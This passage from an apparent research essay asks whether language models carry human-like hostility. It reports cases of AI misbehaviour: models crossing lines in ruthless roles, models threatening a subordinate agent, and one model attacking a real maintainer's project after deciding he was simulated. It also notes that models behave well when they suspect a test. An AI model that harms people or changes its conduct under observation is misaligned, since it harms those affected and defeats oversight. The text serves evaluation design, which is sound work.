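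In about three decisions out of four, the model's default action fit the character. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious, and in one decision out of six it held back where the character would have pressed. But when the character's personality called for crossing a line, five of the six models crossed it about four times out of five, so their caution was a weak safeguard against an explicitly ruthless role. Even without a personality, the model still had the character's name, memories and situation, so its default actions aren't quite direct participation.

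Zhang and colleagues treat each choice as the product of two factors:

P(action) ∝ (how strongly the role calls for it) × (how willing the model is)

Suppose an agent can hold back or attack. Its role favours attacking by 9 to 1, and the model favours holding back by 19 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 19 to 9 in favour of holding back, so the agent attacks in 9 of 28 cases, or 32%. Without the role, it would attack in 5%. But a milder role that favours holding back by 19 to 9 also produces a 32% attack rate if the model has no preference either way. The attack rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish a reluctant model in a vicious role from an indifferent model in a mild one.

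In another setting, *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five personas, including a neutral one and an empathetic one, and scored how well each combination's behaviour reflected a set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. These shares depend on the mix of personas, but 21% is enough to suggest that some differences between models persist when the persona changes.

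#### Did the model take the people to be real?

Researchers often can't tell from a replication whether a model would reenact human enmity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* argues that only the blind condition can test for a standing disposition, but many recent models suspect a test even in that condition.

This premise matters less for safety than for the argument. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer's project while reasoning, wrongly, that the maintainer was simulated. The attack affected a real person, even though it wasn't an act of enmity towards one. A model that habitually decides people aren't real could do a great deal of harm without becoming hostile.

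#### Would the behaviour carry over to cases nobody has tested?

A disposition includes what something would do in conditions it hasn't yet met. Salt is soluble even when dry, and one test is enough to show this because every grain behaves alike in water. But *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour under the conditions someone happened to sample doesn't identify the disposition behind it. For example, two assistants could have identical records of staying polite through 50 insults, even though one would stay polite through anything and the other only until an insult came with a threat to replace it.

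Researchers disagree about how stable these tendencies are. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) analysed dozens of models using both self-reports and tasks, and attributes much of their seeming personality to the way researchers measure it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that answers to questions don't measure how a model tends to behave when deployed. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models, unlike early ones, are consistent enough that describing them as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well. If that holds, it is reasonable to look for dispositions in the newest models, though the finding doesn't show that any of them has a hostile one.

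There is very little evidence about how models treat humans in a high-stakes conflict. Several models threatened a subordinate, but that subordinate was another AI. When Wang, Gu and colleagues told their agents that the other group was human, the agents stopped favouring their own group. Chen's agents withheld points from group members who had betrayed them, but those members were also agents and lost only a few points. No replication has yet supported extrapolating from these results to an assistant that turns on the people running it.

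### When a model fails to match

A peaceful result does not show that the model is safe, either. A model may refuse the task, as gpt-oss-120B often did in the minimal-group experiment, or behave well because the prompt resembles a test. Lin points out that poor performance can come from bad prompting or processing limits as well as from a lack of ability, and these can also explain an absence of hostility.

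A model that never retaliates in 100 runs could still have a true retaliation rate as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would go 100 runs without retaliating about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Over a million similar conversations, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 retaliations.

### "It was only playing a role"

When a model behaves badly in an experiment, the natural defence is that it was only playing a role, and often that is correct. But this is little reassurance once the model has tools, as Shanahan and colleagues, who did most to explain the role-play view, acknowledge. A user who sends real money to a real bank account would find little comfort in learning that the agent was playing a swindler.

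It isn't clear what playing a role means for a system that may have no other self to return to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) doubts that "pretending" is the right word for models, and criticises research on AI scheming for describing behaviour in terms of intentions without enough evidence. That is a fair criticism of how researchers describe their results, but a bank transfer made by a model still goes through whether or not the model was pretending.

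The distinction does matter for prevention. If hostility comes from roles, the dangerous cases are those that resemble a story, such as a prompt that casts the agent as a ruthless negotiator or a long quarrel that drifts towards a familiar plot. Developers can then avoid giving such roles to agents with powerful tools. They can also change what training teaches the model about its character. Marks and colleagues compare this to a school play, where praising a child for playing a bully makes the child a better actor, not a bully as praise for real bullying would. If hostility comes from the model's default character, an unfair or threatening situation could bring it out however the prompt is worded. Filtering roles would not help, and developers would have to retrain the model or limit what it can do.

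### A stronger test

A test of conduct and disposition could use the office with the hostile colleague. The model takes part directly, as an assistant with tools inside an isolated copy of a company's systems, so that it can't hurt anyone. It can help the colleague, ignore them, complain to a manager or damage their files. It has a limited number of actions, so any it spends on damage leave fewer for its own work. In a control version, the colleague is pleasant. If the model damages files just as often in that version, the damage isn't retaliation.

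The researcher then runs the scenario in blind and named versions, and with both a familiar and an invented plot. In a narrated version, a human employee takes the assistant's place, so the researcher can compare the model's predictions about people with what the assistant does. Human volunteers take part in a mild version as a benchmark. The researcher reports refusals and signs of test suspicion separately for every condition.

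How the retaliation rate changes with the situation matters more than the overall rate. People tend to retaliate less when they think the harm was an accident or when someone apologises, and a model that reacts to the situation as people do should too. These invented figures show the share of participants who retaliate.

| Version | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | 40% | 52% | 40% |
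| Accidental deletion | 8% | 14% | 39% |
| Sabotage, then an apology | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Retaliation costs more | 20% | 27% | 40% |

Model B matches the overall human rate of hostility exactly, but its responses don't vary with any of the factors that affect human hostility. Model A is too hostile throughout but follows the human pattern, so its results are better evidence of a human-like reaction. For a similar reason, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* dropped its single replication score and instead reports each effect's direction, its size compared with the human effect, and the conditions under which it appears.

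The researcher should also try weakening the hostility pattern inside the model. If this stops the sabotage, while a random change of the same size doesn't, the pattern is probably part of the cause. The researcher should then measure how active the pattern becomes when the colleague provokes the model, with no artificial stimulation. Without this measurement, the experiment would show only that researchers can make a model hostile.

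*Functional Emotion Without Character* suggests a way to tell a passing reaction from a stable disposition. Researchers sustain a disturbance, remove it, and watch how the model behaves in comparable situations that don't repeat the original cue. In the office, the colleague would stop the sabotage, and the model would get new tasks that don't mention the quarrel. The comparison should include a second model that behaved the same way during the quarrel, but only because its prompt told it to act resentful. If both return to normal at once, the hostility was probably a local response to the text they were given. If only the unprompted model keeps sabotaging the colleague, it has something closer to a grudge.

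### How each outcome should change one's belief

| Result | Most likely reading | Effect on the belief that the assistant would turn on people |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation only when the prompt names the experiment | The model knows the result or acts the part | Almost none |
| Retaliation with the familiar plot but not the invented one | Recall | Almost none |
| Retaliation in narration but not in direct participation | The model can portray enmity, and its default character doesn't show it | Slightly lower, if refusals and test suspicion are rare |
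| Hostile words but no harmful acts | Hostile language, which might or might not lead to action later | Slightly higher |
| Harmful acts in every version, including the control | A danger with a different cause, such as finishing the task at any price | Little change for enmity, much higher for harm in general |
| Blind harmful acts that follow the human pattern and stop when researchers weaken the hostility pattern | A working counterpart of human enmity | Much higher |
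| No retaliation anywhere, with few refusals and little suspicion | No such tendency in the range tested | Lower |

The size of each change depends on how much more likely the result is if the model has the disposition than if it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(result if it has the disposition) / P(result if it doesn't)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the disposition. A role-played replication that names the experiment might succeed 80% of the time if the model has the disposition and 70% of the time if it doesn't, because any capable model can play an angry employee. Success would then raise the 5% only to 5.7%. The stronger test might come out positive 50% of the time with the disposition and 2% of the time without it, so a positive result would raise the 5% to 57%.

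A negative result on the stronger test would lower the 5% to 2.6%. But if the model usually recognises tests and behaves well in them, the chance of a positive result might be only 10% even with the disposition, and a peaceful outcome would lower the 5% only to 4.6%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, making the scenario convincing to the model would probably improve the evidence more than adding thousands of runs of a scenario it recognises as a test.
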